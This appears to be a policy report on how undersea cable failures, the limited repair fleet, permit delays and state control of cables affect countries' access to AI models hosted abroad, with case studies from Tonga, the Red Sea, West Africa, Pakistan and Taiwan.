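The researchers tested the 25 km rule on eleven pairs of cables that, by their account, suffered damage in the same event in 2024, and ten of the pairs shared a landing zone. This is weaker support than ten separate events would provide, because the ten pairs come from three events, and six of them from one suspected rock slide off Côte d'Ivoire. Two other pairs include a cable, SEA-ME-WE 5, that is missing from the paper's own description of the Red Sea cuts. The slide also happened at sea, away from any beach, so a shared landing zone is probably best read as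 a sign that two cables run close together for part of their length. It doesn't prove that traffic between two particular cities depends on that zone, since a long cable may reach a landing station by a side branch. The rule can also miss shared dangers. Two Baltic cables broke within a day of each other, apparently because of one ship's anchor, although their landing points are 357 km apart.

The same thing happens on land, where operators connect their networks in a few large buildings. Sahoo and Acharya compared 47 operators and found that in 153 of the 1,081 possible pairs, both operators have equipment on the same campus in Marseille. A fire there could affect a customer's main and backup providers at once.

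One of their cases is East Africa, where the cables SEACOM and EASSy both land at Mombasa, Djibouti and Mtunzini in South Africa, and both broke near Mtunzini in May 2024. Liquid, an operator in the EASSy consortium, shares 14 buildings with the company SEACOM, the largest overlap in the sample. A Kenyan firm that buys one connection from SEACOM and a backup from Liquid may therefore have routes that are far from independent. Only the operators could confirm which cables carry its data.

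Internet routing data didn't help find such cases. A search for networks that lost routes within the same minute during known cable damage found no match among twelve pairs that should have shown one, whereas 44% of randomly shifted records produced a match by chance.

### What changes when the traffic is AI

The Kiel model describes all internet traffic in 2023. It leaves out newer cables such as Echo and Bifrost, in service since 2025, which Google and Meta routed around the South China Sea. It also uses each cable's potential capacity, which makes rerouting look easier than it would be with the equipment operators have installed. The paper is still a conference draft, and its estimates may change.

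AI requests need a path to a host state, and the companies commit to running models on both sides of the Atlantic. The corridors with the most traffic, in the English Channel and off New York, may therefore matter less for AI access than the table suggests. If every transatlantic cable failed, users in Paris could still reach models in Europe, unless login or routing depended on servers in the United States. The Red Sea carries about a third as much traffic as the shelf off New York, but it is one of the main routes to a host state for the countries of East Africa, which have no listed models of their own.

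For AI, the Kiel model probably overstates the harm from detours and understates the harm from isolation. In the example of countries A and B, the detour did two-thirds as much harm as losing the connection altogether. But someone reading a chatbot's answer would barely notice 77 extra milliseconds, while losing the connection would cut off the whole service. The model also lets firms replace data from one country with data from another, but a country that can't reach any host state has no foreign substitute for Claude or GPT.

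The table combines each country's routes with the models that companies commit to running there.

| Kind of country | Example | Frontier models at home | What would cut it off from models abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host of the newest models | United States | Yes | Few requests need to cross the sea |
| Host of some models, separated from the others by sea | Japan, South Korea, Australia | Some, often not the newest | Loss of all its cables |
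| No listed models, but a land border with a host | Mexico | None | Loss of its land links and its cables |
| No listed models, cables in two directions | Kenya | None | Breaks in both directions at the same time |
| Older models only, all cables within reach of one navy | Taiwan | Older versions of Claude | A coordinated attack |
| No listed models, one or two cables | Small island states | None | One or two faults |

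South Korea has ten undersea cables, fewer than Taiwan, and relies on them just as Taiwan does because no land cables run through North Korea. It is better placed for AI because some Claude and Gemini models run in the country. If all ten cables failed, Korean users might keep access to those models, though probably only if copies of the login and routing systems also ran there.

Kenya depends on models hosted abroad for every request, but its cables run both north and south. Data that can't pass through the Red Sea can go around South Africa, with a delay that hardly matters for text. The double cable break at Mtunzini hit the southern route, so Kenya still had the northern one. Kenya would lose most of its access if a fault hit the southern route during a long Red Sea closure.

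Taiwan has 14 cables, more than many countries that host no models. In ordinary years it is safer than those countries, because unrelated accidents are very unlikely to break all 14 at once. But a hostile navy could cut them all. The most advanced of the three companies' models still available in Taiwan would then be the older Claude models that Google runs on the island.

Small island states with one or two cables are the most exposed in ordinary years. An anchor or a landslide can isolate them, and they have no domestic frontier model to use instead.

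## What happens to AI services when cables fail?

How a cable break affects users depends on how much capacity remains. If other cables have room, data takes a longer route and answers start later. If the other cables fill up, some data gets lost on the way and requests stall or fail. If no cable is left, users lose access to everything hosted abroad, including frontier AI.

| Failure | Cables lost | What users noticed | Repair |
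|---|---|---|---|
| Tonga, January 2022 | The only international cable | Almost total loss of service | 38 days |
| Matsu Islands (Taiwan), February 2023 | Both cables | Loss of internet access | Several weeks |
| Vietnam, early 2023 | All five, at least in part | Slow service at busy hours | Months |
| Red Sea, February 2024 | Three | Disruption in East Africa, slower routes elsewhere | Microsoft expected May |
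| West Africa, March 2024 | Four | Lost service in parts of West Africa, failing cloud services in South Africa | Microsoft expected April |
| Red Sea, September 2025 | Four | Delays between Europe and Asia, some failures near the break | Estimated at 2–6 weeks |
| Pakistan, mid-2026 | One | Little, because operators rerouted traffic | Complete by 3 July |

Only the West African case has direct evidence about an AI product. The evidence in the other cases is about networks and cloud services, so any effect on AI is inferred.

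### Longer routes

On 6 September 2025 four cables broke near Jeddah in Saudi Arabia, probably because a ship dragged its anchor across them. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, found that delays grew by 100–200 milliseconds on long routes, such as those between AWS and Europe, but hardly any data was lost (Hicks, *Diving Into the Red Sea Cable Cuts & More Outage News*).

Bhatia (2025), in *Submarine cable cuts at Jeddah impact connectivity in the Indian subcontinent*, traced a detour from Europe to India that went through Washington and Los Angeles and then across the Pacific. The route was more than 25,000 km long, while Frankfurt and Mumbai are about 6,500 km apart in a straight line.

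Someone reading a chatbot's answer would have waited at most a fifth of a second longer for the first words. An agent making 200 calls in a row would have taken 20 to 40 seconds longer. The delay would have affected voice assistants most.

Microsoft's notice about the cuts is the closest thing to a report on AI, because its cloud, Azure, sells access to GPT models. According to the copy in IsDown's *Increased network latency on traffic routes through the Middle East* (2025), Microsoft rerouted the traffic without interruption and expected delays until ships repaired the cables over the following weeks. Kentik (2025), another monitoring company, tracked the delays between cloud companies' data centres. There seem to be no published measurements of how ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini performed for users in the region.

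Places close to the break did worse. Hicks reports that routes through Jeddah lost data, which affected connections from Dubai to India. Routes out of Riyadh, which usually reach the sea at Jeddah, also lost data, according to Hicks. Users in the Emirates reported slow internet, and Pakistan's largest operator lost capacity. Ponraj describes unstable cloud applications and delayed payments in *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down*.

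### Full cables

When more data arrives than a link can carry, the equipment discards the excess. The sender's software detects the loss, sends the missing data again and slows down. Users see stalls, and if a stall lasts too long, the app cancels the request. Unlike a detour, congestion disrupts only some requests, and it's worst at busy hours.

The best-documented case began on 24 February 2024, when cables in the Red Sea were cut. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure's March outage in South Africa due to subsea cable cuts*, the likely cause was a cargo ship that drifted with its anchor down after a Houthi attack. Porcellacchia and colleagues cite an estimate that the cuts affected 25% of European and South Asian internet traffic. This probably means traffic between the two regions, since in their own model only 6.5% of global traffic passes through the Red Sea.

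Microsoft lost capacity along Africa's east coast, but its customers noticed nothing (Microsoft, 2024). Its South African data centres had four separate routes to the rest of the world and could run on one. Microsoft had also requested extra capacity on 5 February, after press reports of threats to Red Sea cables.

The extra capacity wasn't ready on 14 March, when an earthquake or underwater landslide off Côte d'Ivoire broke four cables on the west coast: WACS, MainOne, SAT-3 and ACE. Part of a Microsoft router then failed. Hundreds of such parts fail in the company's network every day, normally without effect, but this one was on the last remaining route. Microsoft's engineers put the total loss at three and a half of the four routes.

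Customers had trouble from 10:33 UTC, half an hour after the cables broke, and Microsoft's measure of network availability fell as low as 77%. McLeod (2024) reports that many South African companies lost access to email. ThousandEyes' *Outage analysis Africa undersea cable cut March 14 2024* (2024) reports data loss on connections to Outlook and slower connections to AWS.

Microsoft first sent less data by postponing copying between its own data centres, and it gave the more important services priority. Availability rose above 97% as offices closed, then fell to 96% at eight the next morning, South African time, when people came back to work. The last losses stopped at 11:00 UTC, about 24 hours after they began, when Microsoft moved capacity from Lagos to South Africa. Customers in Lagos then had to reach Microsoft through other companies' networks. New capacity arrived on 17 and 18 March,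 and Microsoft expected the west coast repairs to last into April.

Pakistan's shortage lasted much longer. The News' *Internet services restored* reports that faults in two cables, in June and August 2024, left the country 1,750 Gbps short, and that full service took four months to return. At 80 kbps per reader, the missing capacity could have carried streamed answers to about 22 million people at once. Text would have taken up little of the remaining capacity, so this figure doesn't measure how many people lost access to AI.

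A year later the Pakistani provider Cybernet made up for cable damage by buying extra capacity on other cables, including one called PEACE. According to Dawn's *ISP says its internet services will be fully restored across country*, PEACE then broke in the Red Sea on 20 October 2025, and customers had slow connections in the evenings. Part of Cybernet's backup ran through the same sea where several cables had broken the month before.

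All five of Vietnam's undersea cables had faults in early 2023, and the country reportedly lost about three-quarters of its undersea capacity at the worst point. Operators bought capacity on land routes through neighbouring countries, so users mostly had slow service instead of none.

The 2026 fault in Pakistan was milder. The Express Tribune's *Internet services return to normal* (2026) reports that operators moved traffic to other links while the owners of the SEA-ME-WE 5 cable repaired it. According to Nukta, an April 2024 fault on the same cable slowed some users but not others, depending on how much backup their operator had.

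Such mild cases are probably the norm. *Bitcoin Under Stress* (Wu and Neumueller, 2026) matched 68 cable incidents from 2014 to 2025 with visible disturbances in internet traffic. In 87% of these incidents, fewer than 5% of the computers in the Bitcoin network dropped out. Bitcoin is less vulnerable to cable failures than Claude, because its computers are spread across about 90 countries and can replace each other, while a Claude user needs to reach one of a few data centres.

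### No cable left

A volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable on 15 January 2022. Satellite links restored limited service within days, but the cable wasn't back in service until 22 February. ChatGPT launched ten months after the eruption, so the outage provides no direct evidence about AI services. Today the same break would leave Tongans with only satellite links to frontier models.

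The only two cables serving Taiwan's Matsu Islands broke in February 2023, disrupting internet access for the 14,000 inhabitants for several weeks. Walberg and Connell (2025) report that the loss harmed banking, commerce and government. They don't discuss AI, but an outage that stops a bank from processing payments probably also cuts off its access to AI services hosted abroad.

When the West African cables broke in March 2024, South African customers had congestion, while people in Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Benin and Liberia lost much of their international connection. The Internet Society reported outages in several African countries on the day of the break. Microsoft's figures cover only the company's own network and its South African data centres, so they leave out these users.

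### How a model can run locally and still fail

A cable break can stop an AI assistant even when its model runs locally, because other essential steps may depend on servers abroad. Those steps may transfer only a few kilobytes. Suppose a clinic in Johannesburg uses an assistant whose model runs in the same city. Before the model receives a question, one server checks the doctor's login, another fetches the encryption keys and a third may check that the clinic has paid. The assistant then looks up the patient's record in a database and perhaps searches medical journals.

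Microsoft's review of the March 2024 disruption shows that cable failures can impair cloud services even when they run locally. Many customers used services hosted in South Africa, but some of those services had to call data centres abroad over the congested cables. The 21 affected services included Entra ID, which handles logins; Key Vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys; Cosmos DB, a database; and Cognitive Services, a family of ready-made AI tools for speech, images and text. Microsoft didn't publish how long each service was impaired or whether GPT models were among the AI tools affected.

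Failed calls affect agents more than chatbots because agents make so many calls. If each call has a 5% chance of failing, a request that needs ten calls succeeds 60% of the time, while an agent that needs 200 calls almost never finishes. If each failed call is retried once, the ten-call request succeeds about 98% of the time and the agent about 61%. A second retry raises the agent's success rate to about 98%.

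This arithmetic holds only if failures are independent, but congestion causes them in bursts, so an immediate second attempt is likely to hit the same burst. Microsoft advised customers to wait longer after each failed attempt, which adds delay but gives the congestion a chance to clear.

The link that breaks may also be far from the customer. In April 2024 a faulty update to a database in Microsoft's West US region stopped some customers of Azure Databricks, a data-analysis service, from logging in, including some who used the service in two other regions that relied on the same database for login. A cable failure that cut off access to the database would have had a similar effect.

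Companies can remove such dependencies. After the African outage, Microsoft began moving more services into its South African data centres so that they would need to send fewer requests abroad. QContact, which runs customer-service software on Azure, prepared capacity at AWS's Cape Town data centres so that it could move its South African clients' voice calls there (QContact, 2024).

### Cables and other causes of AI downtime

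Most AI outages have nothing to do with cables. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined 156 serious incidents on a Microsoft platform for running AI models between April and June 2025, nearly two a day. About 60% came from the software that runs the models, often because requests timed out. About 20% came from infrastructure problems such as faulty machines or a shortage of chips. The rest involved badly configured models or operating mistakes, and none of the listed causes is a cable fault.

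The study would probably miss cable faults. Its sample covers two middle grades of Microsoft's severity scale, and a break that affected a whole region might be graded higher. Its data also come from inside the service, so when a user in Accra can't reach the data centre, the model's servers receive no request and record no error. The study therefore describes failures that affect connected users, and about 96% of its incidents affected only one access point.

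OpenAI's large outages had similar internal causes. The company traced an outage of more than four hours in December 2024 to a new monitoring tool that overloaded the systems managing its servers. In June 2025, an operating-system update cut many of its chips off from the network inside its data centres.

Status records don't reliably show how much cable faults matter. Microsoft took its Red Sea notice off the main status page on 10 September 2025, after several days of stable operation, although it still expected weeks of repairs. IsDown's copy of the notice lists the event as minor and lasting about 18 hours. ThousandEyes counted 308 outages worldwide in the week of the cuts, the same number as in its busiest week of August, so the cuts don't stand out in the total.

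But cable failures can last longer than other failures. The database fault of April 2024 lasted about three hours, and an error in the internet addresses of Microsoft's Chinese data centres that month lasted just over two. The African cable outage lasted a day, and would have lasted longer without spare capacity to move. Engineers can usually undo a bad update remotely. Microsoft's Frank Rey told customers that a land cable takes four to eight hours to repair on average, but an undersea cable takes weeks.

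Software faults cut off users in London or Tokyo from a model much more often than cable faults do, but a single cable break could leave a user in Tonga without access for more hours than years of ordinary outages.

### The simulated loss of Taiwan's cables

No country of Taiwan's size has lost all its modern cables, so the only estimates of the effects come from simulations. Porcellacchia and colleagues simulate the loss of every cable segment in the Taiwan Strait or within 100 km of the island. This affects 20 cable systems, including all 14 that connect Taiwan to other countries, which carry more than 99% of its external traffic.

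Satellites could replace very little of Taiwan's cable capacity. The cables can carry about 83 Tbps, while the island's satellite capacity was about 2 Gbps, or roughly 0.0025% as much, according to government figures from 2023. The government has since set up more than 700 satellite ground stations, but it reserves them for emergency messages and low-quality video between officials. SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite network, did not serve Taiwan as of mid-2026, after talks failed over a rule requiring a local partner to own most of a joint venture. Even with Starlink, only a handful of satellites would be over the island at any moment, providing a few hundred Gbps at most.

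The simulation assumes that Taiwan has Starlink and that satellites carry 1% of its former cable traffic. Taiwan's loss still "exceeds 2.2", while its neighbours lose little because they can use other cables. The paper doesn't state the unit for this figure, but it is almost certainly percent of income, the unit of the paper's other loss maps.

The model's formula supports this reading. With ρ at 3 and η at 0.5, a country that loses all data from abroad loses about a quarter of ln(1 ÷ d), where d is the share of its data that comes from within the country. A loss of 2.2% implies d is about 92%, which is plausible because most of a country's data traffic is domestic. If 2.2 were the formula's result before conversion to percent, Taiwan would lose 89% of its income, and only 0.015% of its data would come from within the country.

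The 2.2% loss of income lasts only as long as the cables are out, so if ships restored them after a month, Taiwan would lose less than 0.2% of a year's income. Hsu (2026), a former Taiwanese legislator who testified to a commission of the US Congress, expects far worse. He argues that a cut would paralyse financial markets and disrupt chipmaking, which needs international connections to transfer designs, coordinate suppliers and oversee production. The simulation leaves out lost chip exports, so it also understates the harm to other countries that need Taiwanese chips to run AI.

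Estimates based on real cable breaks are larger too. *Digital Disasters*, a study of 164 economies published by the French development foundation Ferdi, compares countries before and after accidental breaks between 2008 and 2019. It finds that GDP per person fell by 4–6% within four to five years, with losses concentrated in countries that had few alternative routes. An effect this large and lasting is hard to explain, since repairs usually take weeks and most faults barely disturb traffic. But if even part of it is right, the simulated loss for Taiwan is too low, because it leaves out damage that continues after the repair.

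### A cable war in the South China Sea

The second simulation disables all 209 cable segments in the South China Sea, which belong to 82 systems. Porcellacchia and colleagues base this scenario on the world wars, when each side cut dozens of the other's cables. Losses are large in the surrounding countries and extend to parts of Africa and the Near East that use the same corridor. Satellites don't prevent these losses, even under generous assumptions about Starlink.

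These losses appear on a map, with no figure for each country. The colour scale stops at 0.6%, so a country that loses 0.7% of its income looks the same as one that loses 5%. The map is therefore better for seeing how widely the harm spreads than how severe the worst cases are.

### What the simulations leave out for work that depends on AI

In the simulations, a gigabyte of films from the United States counts as much as a gigabyte of answers from an AI model there, although the answers would fill thousands of books. If AI made up 1.6% of the data Taiwan receives from abroad, the share in the earlier example of an operator with most of its video stored locally, then by the formula losing only AI would cost about 0.03% of income. A firm whose programmers direct AI agents all day would lose a far larger share of its income. The network data are also from 2023, before many firms worked this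 way.

The model also assumes that data from within a country keeps flowing when the cables break, but some domestic services need a login or a database abroad. If a tenth of Taiwan's domestic data also became unavailable for this reason, the country's loss would rise from 2.2% to nearly 5% of income.

Measuring by volume can also exaggerate the harm to AI use. Satellites that carry 1% of normal traffic make little difference in the simulation, but they could matter a lot for text. At 80 kbps per reader, 200 Gbps from Starlink could carry answers to 2.5 million people at once if nothing else used the link. The 2 Gbps in the government's 2023 figures could serve 25,000.

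## Who repairs cables, and can repair be delayed or refused?

A broken cable stays out of service until a specialised ship sails to the fault, lifts the cable and rejoins it. Companies own nearly all of these ships and send them out under contract to cable owners, often after a government has given permission to work in its waters. A country that has lost its connection to AI models abroad may have no influence over the shipowner, the government or the cable owners who decide which fault is repaired first.

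### How a repair works

Engineers on shore find a fault by sending pulses of light down the fibres and timing the reflections. Light travels 100 km down a fibre and back in about a millisecond, so a reflection that arrives after 4.2 milliseconds puts the break about 420 km away. Readings from the cable's power supply can also give a rough position.

Some faults don't need immediate repair. *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* (Constable, Mauldin and Burdette, 2025) reports that about half of cable faults are shunt faults, in which damaged insulation lets electricity leak but the fibres stay whole. A cable with a shunt fault can often carry data until a repair ship is free.

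The owner then calls the company that holds its maintenance contract. In a consortium zone, the cable owners share the cost of keeping ships on standby. Each pays an annual fee based on the length of its cable in the zone, plus running costs whenever it calls out a ship. Under a private agreement, each owner negotiates its own price with a ship operator, which bears the risk that too few owners sign up. The two systems overlap in many regions, but 10,000–15,000 km of cable falls outside both.

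If several cables in a zone fail together, someone has to decide which to repair first. Brookes (2026), the head of US naval intelligence, told a commission of Congress in written answers (*Question for the Record Response*) that the decision depends largely on how much traffic each fault affects, what alternatives remain, and which permits have been granted. These criteria can conflict for a small island state with only one cable. The cable carries little traffic, which lowers its priority, but the island has no alternative, which raises it.

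A repair ship can usually leave within 24 hours of the call. It carries spare cable and, if needed, repeaters from an onshore depot. The voyage takes seven to eight days on average and can take two weeks. In water shallower than 1,500 metres, the crew sends down a remotely operated vehicle to fetch the cable. In deeper water, they drag a grapnel along the seabed until it catches.

On deck, the crew cut out the damaged part and splice in a new length. Technicians strip and clean each glass fibre, and a machine aligns the ends and melts them together with an electric arc. The crew then seal the joint in a waterproof case, test the line and lower the cable. A vehicle buries it with jets of water where anchors or fishing gear might hit it again. Brookes estimates that the work on site takes one to three days in shallow water and a week or more in deep water, so a shallow repair often takes less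 time than the voyage.

Brookes gives an average of 51 days per repair for 2024 and names permits, ship availability and weather among the causes of delay. A typical repair may take less time, because a few very long delays can raise the average. For example, if one repair out of 200 took 1,000 days, it would raise the year's average by about five days.

### The repair fleet

Constable and colleagues list 62 ships that lay or repair undersea telecoms cables, and Brookes counts about 65. Nikolich and Gallo (2026), in *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?*, put the number equipped for repairs at about 22. The 62 ships listed by Constable and colleagues include 22 maintenance ships and 12 that both lay and repair cable. The table sorts these 34 by home port, with ages as of 2025.

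| Home port | Maintenance ships | Ages in years | Ships that lay and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific, including Japan and Indonesia | 10 | 12–43 | 9 |
| Atlantic | 5 | 14–34 | 1 |
| Baltic | 2 | 47 and 53 | 0 |
| Middle East | 2 | 9 and 54 | 0 |
| Mediterranean | 1 | 38 | 1 |
| Africa | 1 | 42 | 0 |
| No fixed region | 1 | 34 | 1 |

The other 28 ships lay new cable, but some of them could also do repairs. Constable and colleagues class the *Bold Maverick* as an installation ship, for example, while an official list from the International Telecommunication Union describes it as able to lay and repair cable. More than 34 ships could therefore be available in a crisis, if their owners were willing to interrupt other projects.

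The 22 maintenance ships are 31 years old on average. Operators expect a cable ship to last about 40 years, and six of the 22 are already older than that. The only ship listed under Africa is Orange Marine's *Léon Thévenin*, which is 42. The 4,700 km voyage from Cape Town to Mombasa takes about nine days at 12 knots, so a repair off Kenya could take well over a week even if the ship were idle in Cape Town when the cable broke.

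The largest owners of cable ships are France's Alcatel Submarine Networks and America's SubCom, with seven each, though SubCom uses all of its ships to lay cable. Companies based in Asia own 53% of the whole fleet. Chinese companies own seven ships, three of which belong to S.B. Submarine Systems (SBSS) of Shanghai.

The fleet is old partly because maintenance contracts typically last five years. A new ship costs $105–120 million and takes three to five years to build, and its owner can't be sure of customers for most of its working life. Operators have therefore preferred to convert second-hand ships, many from the oil industry. Constable and colleagues estimate that the industry needs 15 replacements and five additional ships by 2040, at a cost of about $3 billion. Brookes counts at least six cable ships on order. In the industry survey by Constable and colleagues, half the cable owners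 said they would pay more for shorter queues or faster repairs, and 30% said they would not.

### Why simultaneous faults matter more than the yearly total

Cables need about 200 repairs a year. Panayamadam (2026), in a paper for the Valentia Island Symposium, finds that this number has barely changed since 2013, although the total length of cable has grown by 77%, and attributes this to better burial and route planning.

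If each repair occupies a ship for two weeks, including the voyage, 200 repairs take 400 ship-weeks. The 22 maintenance ships have 1,144 ship-weeks a year between them, so ordinary faults use about 35% of their time, or 26% if there are 150 repairs. The two-week assumption is close to the 16 days per repair in Constable and colleagues' model, which needs the equivalent of 16 ships, each working 210 days a year, for about 210 repairs.

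In a hypothetical zone with three ships and 15 faults a year, faults that come one at a time use 30 of the 156 available ship-weeks, and each cable is back in two weeks. If all 15 happen on the same day, the ships can repair only three cables every two weeks, and the last one returns after ten weeks. The average cable is out for six weeks, three times as long, although the number of faults is the same. If one ship is also unavailable, the last cable returns after 16 weeks.

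By the same figures, three ships can mend 1.5 cables a week, so an attacker who cuts two a week can keep the repair queue growing. Nikolich and Gallo stress that an attacker could do this by striking in several seas at once. An attacker can also cut one cable in several places, so that it carries no traffic from end to end until ships have mended every break.

For access to AI, repairing the first cable matters far more than repairing the last. Taiwan's international cables can carry an average of about 6 Tbps each. At 80 kbps per reader, one such cable could stream answers to about 75 million people, three times Taiwan's population. After a total loss, text requests could recover within two weeks if three ships could work undisturbed and operators limited films and other heavy traffic. Restoring full capacity would take far longer.

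In practice some zones already have queues. Repair ships in the Atlantic are busy 25–40% of the time, according to Constable and colleagues, while those in Southeast Asia, where slightly more than half of the world's repairs take place, often exceed 80–90%. A simple model shows what this does to waiting times. If one ship serves faults that arrive at random, and repairs vary in length, the average wait before the ship is free is

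u ÷ (1 − u) × repair time

where u is the share of time the ship is busy. With repairs that average two weeks, the wait is six days at 30% and three weeks at 60%, the ceiling that Constable and colleagues use for planning. At 85% it is eleven weeks. Several ships that share a queue wait less than this at every level, but their waits also climb steeply as they approach full use. A burst of faults in Southeast Asia would therefore join a queue, whereas the same burst in the Atlantic would find most ships idle.

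### Waiting for a permit

A repair ship may be available and loaded but still have to wait for permission. Permit rules differ between a country's territorial waters, which reach 12 nautical miles from shore, and its exclusive economic zone, which reaches 200. Murphy (2025), in *Redundancy, Resiliency, Repair*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that crews may also need visas, sometimes with biometric data. India can require a company to post a bond. Indonesia requires Indonesian-flagged ships and crews, which delays repairs when few are available.

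Governments can remove much of this delay. A panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Panel 1* cited Britain, Singapore and Ireland as models for fast approval of repairs. In 2019, Southeast Asian countries agreed on guidelines for faster permits, but they aren't binding.

In the South China Sea, China may have no legal right to require some of the repair permits it demands. It claims almost the entire sea, inside a "nine-dash line" that its neighbours reject. Under international law, states are not supposed to interfere with repairs outside their territorial sea, but The Economist's *The AI boom and geopolitics are rewiring Asia’s oceans* reports that any repair inside the line needs approval from officials in Beijing. According to VOA, approvals to repair or lay cables have sometimes taken months. The delays have caused particular trouble for Vietnam, whose old cables fail repeatedly. VOA suggests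 the delays may be retaliation for American decisions to block cables to Hong Kong.

The best-documented delay involves the Singapore–Japan Cable 2 (SJC2), a 10,500 km system. *China seeks to control Asian subsea cable systems* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2023) reports that Chinese objections and slow permits delayed it by more than a year, even though China Mobile International was one of its owners. SJC2 was a new cable, so the case is only indirect evidence about repairs. Delaying a new cable doesn't interrupt existing service, and a government that holds up construction may be less willing to prolong an outage that also affects its own companies.

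VOA describes delays but no refusals. A delay can serve the same purpose as a refusal, and it is hard to prove deliberate because ordinary paperwork can also take months. If China held up a permit for two months after one of Vietnam's five cables broke, Vietnamese users would probably have slower internet in the evenings but still be able to reach Claude or ChatGPT. If all five were broken, Vietnam would have only its land routes through neighbouring countries for those two months.

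Repairs on cables that avoid the waters China claims, such as Echo and the new Apricot, don't need Beijing's approval. Vietnam has less choice of cable routes because its coast faces those waters.

### A repair company that doesn't sail

Cable owners around Japan, Korea and Taiwan rely on the Yokohama Zone, a consortium agreement with three ship operators. One of the operators, SBSS, began in 1995 as a joint venture with Britain's Global Marine. Its majority owner is China Communications Services, which the state-owned China Telecommunications Corporation controls. SBSS has repaired cables that belong to Google and Meta. Nikolich and Gallo argue that in a conflict over Taiwan, Beijing wouldn't need to sabotage a cable, because it could "simply decline to sail and repair".

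This threat seems weak in peacetime. None of the ten dedicated maintenance ships based in the Asia-Pacific region belongs to a Chinese company; their owners are based in Singapore, Britain, Japan and Malaysia. Constable and colleagues class only one of SBSS's three ships, the *Fu Hai*, as a repair ship, but w.media's *S.B. Submarine Systems Company expands Fleet with a new Cable Ship* (2022) reports that the company bought the *Fu Tai* for maintenance too. If SBSS kept its ships in port, the region would lose one of 19 ships that do repairs, or three of 21 if all of the company's ships are counted.

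Replacing them might still be slow. Other operators have contracts elsewhere, and Southeast Asia's ships are already the busiest in the world. The Atlantic has spare ships, but the voyage from France to Taiwan takes about five weeks at 12 knots. In the example of 15 faults, losing one ship in three added six weeks. A refusal would therefore do the most harm in the first month or two after a large burst of faults, when a blockading power would most want to delay repairs.

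China also has reasons to keep SBSS working. Chinese telecoms companies own shares in cables that SBSS repairs, and its customers could move to a rival when their contracts end. A Chinese company's stake doesn't always protect a cable, as the SJC2 delay shows. But in that case the state only withheld a permit, whereas if SBSS refused repairs, a state-controlled firm would lose income and damage its reputation. China has little reason to accept those losses in an ordinary dispute, but it might in a war.

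American officials have worried more about spying than about refusal. The Prague Security Studies Institute's *S.B. Submarine Systems and China Communications Service* (2024) reports their concern that SBSS ships often hide from radio and satellite tracking and could tamper with the cables they lift. China's embassy in Washington replied that Chinese companies were doing normal business within the law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US-China Maritime Hegemony Clash*. If American owners stop hiring SBSS over this concern, the zone loses the same ships it would lose if China refused repairs, but in peacetime, when the owners have time to contract others.

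### Repairs in a war zone

In a war over Taiwan, the other companies' ships might not sail either. A repair ship has to hold its position over a fault for days, which makes it an easy target. Murphy reports that insurance for repair ships in the Red Sea became very hard to get after Houthi forces in Yemen began attacking shipping. Without insurance, a private owner is unlikely to risk its crew or a ship that would cost $100 million or more to replace.

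China could therefore block repairs around Taiwan without SBSS, by making the water too dangerous for other repair ships. This weakens Nikolich and Gallo's argument about ownership but supports their wider concern that nobody has arranged for repairs in wartime. In the earlier example, text requests recover in two weeks only if repair ships can work undisturbed, which they probably couldn't do off a blockaded Taiwan. Murphy recommends that US allies send naval vessels to accompany repair ships in conflicts. An escort might protect a ship from a drone or a patrol boat, but repairing a cable during a blockade would require a government willing to fight the blockading navy.

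The US government has not operated a cable repair ship of its own since 2025, when the navy deactivated the *Zeus* after four decades of service. The government now relies on the Cable Security Fleet, a programme that contracts privately owned, US-flagged cable ships it can call on in an emergency. SubCom enrolled two ships, the *Dependable* and the *Decisive*, when the programme began in 2021. If each repair takes two weeks, the two ships together can mend one cable a week. The United States had 90 cables in operation or planned in July 2025, according to Murphy, so an attack that damaged 15 of them would keep both ships busy for about 15 weeks.

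Nikolich and Gallo want Congress to pay for a larger Cable Security Fleet and a federal authority with emergency powers to decide which cables to repair first. Murphy suggests converting naval ships or building more repair ships with public money. Both proposals would do more for allies' access to AI than for American access, because American users rarely need an undersea cable to reach a model. The federal authority would have to choose, for example, between repairing a cable that the US military uses and one that reconnects Taiwan, and Nikolich and Gallo don't say how it should weigh the two.

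Time is a bigger obstacle than money to adding repair ships. Hudson Institute's *Part of Your World* cites an estimate that losing its digital communications would cost Taiwan about $55 million a day. A new maintenance ship costs about as much as two days of such an outage, but takes three to five years to build. Even converting an existing ship takes about a year once the owner has found a suitable one, so any extra ships have to be ready before the cables break.

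## Can the states that own or license cables cut others off from AI?

A government can keep another country's data off a cable without damaging the cable or delaying its repair. It can order companies under its authority to stop carrying that data (a cable embargo) or refuse a landing licence, the permission a company needs to bring a cable ashore. It can also influence who builds a cable by subsidising one supplier or threatening another with sanctions. These measures all affect films and bank payments as well as AI. A government with authority over the company behind a model can instead order that company to refuse a customer.

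### Who owns the routes

Porcellacchia and colleagues define a country's dependence on the United States as the share of its data that crosses at least one cable with an American owner. If a country exchanges 60 units of data with the United States, all over a partly American-owned cable, and 40 with Europe, half of it over such a cable, its dependence is 80%. A second American-owned cable on the same route does not raise this figure, because one is enough to intercept or block the data.

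By this measure, about 70% of global data flows depend on American cables, up from less than 20% in the early 1990s, and 20–30% depend on Chinese ones. The shares overlap because some data crosses both countries' cables, and American and Chinese companies own some cables jointly.

The 70% overstates what Washington could block. One American part-owner makes the whole cable count as American. Microsoft's stake, for example, makes SeaMeWe-6, a new cable from Singapore to France, partly American, although most of its owners are Asian and Middle Eastern telecoms companies. But a company that owns one fibre pair out of ten can normally shut off only its own pair. The figure also includes data that Americans exchange with other countries.

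### What an embargo would cost the target

To estimate the effect of an embargo, the researchers simulate barring one country at a time from every cable with an American owner, while all other countries keep full access. That country's data moves to the remaining cables, and they estimate the lost income the same way they do for a cable cut. They then repeat this for cables with a Chinese owner.

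An American embargo would cause the largest losses in Central and South America, where few cables lack an American owner. Many countries in Europe and East Asia also send much of their data over American cables, but they have other cables to switch to. A Chinese embargo would do less harm overall because Chinese cables are less central to the network and the countries that use them have more alternatives. Most of the harm would fall on neighbouring Asian economies and some African countries. Porcellacchia and colleagues conclude that the United States can spy on data almost everywhere but can coerce countries mainly in its own region.

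These results come as maps and, like the model's other losses, are a better guide to who would suffer most than to how much.

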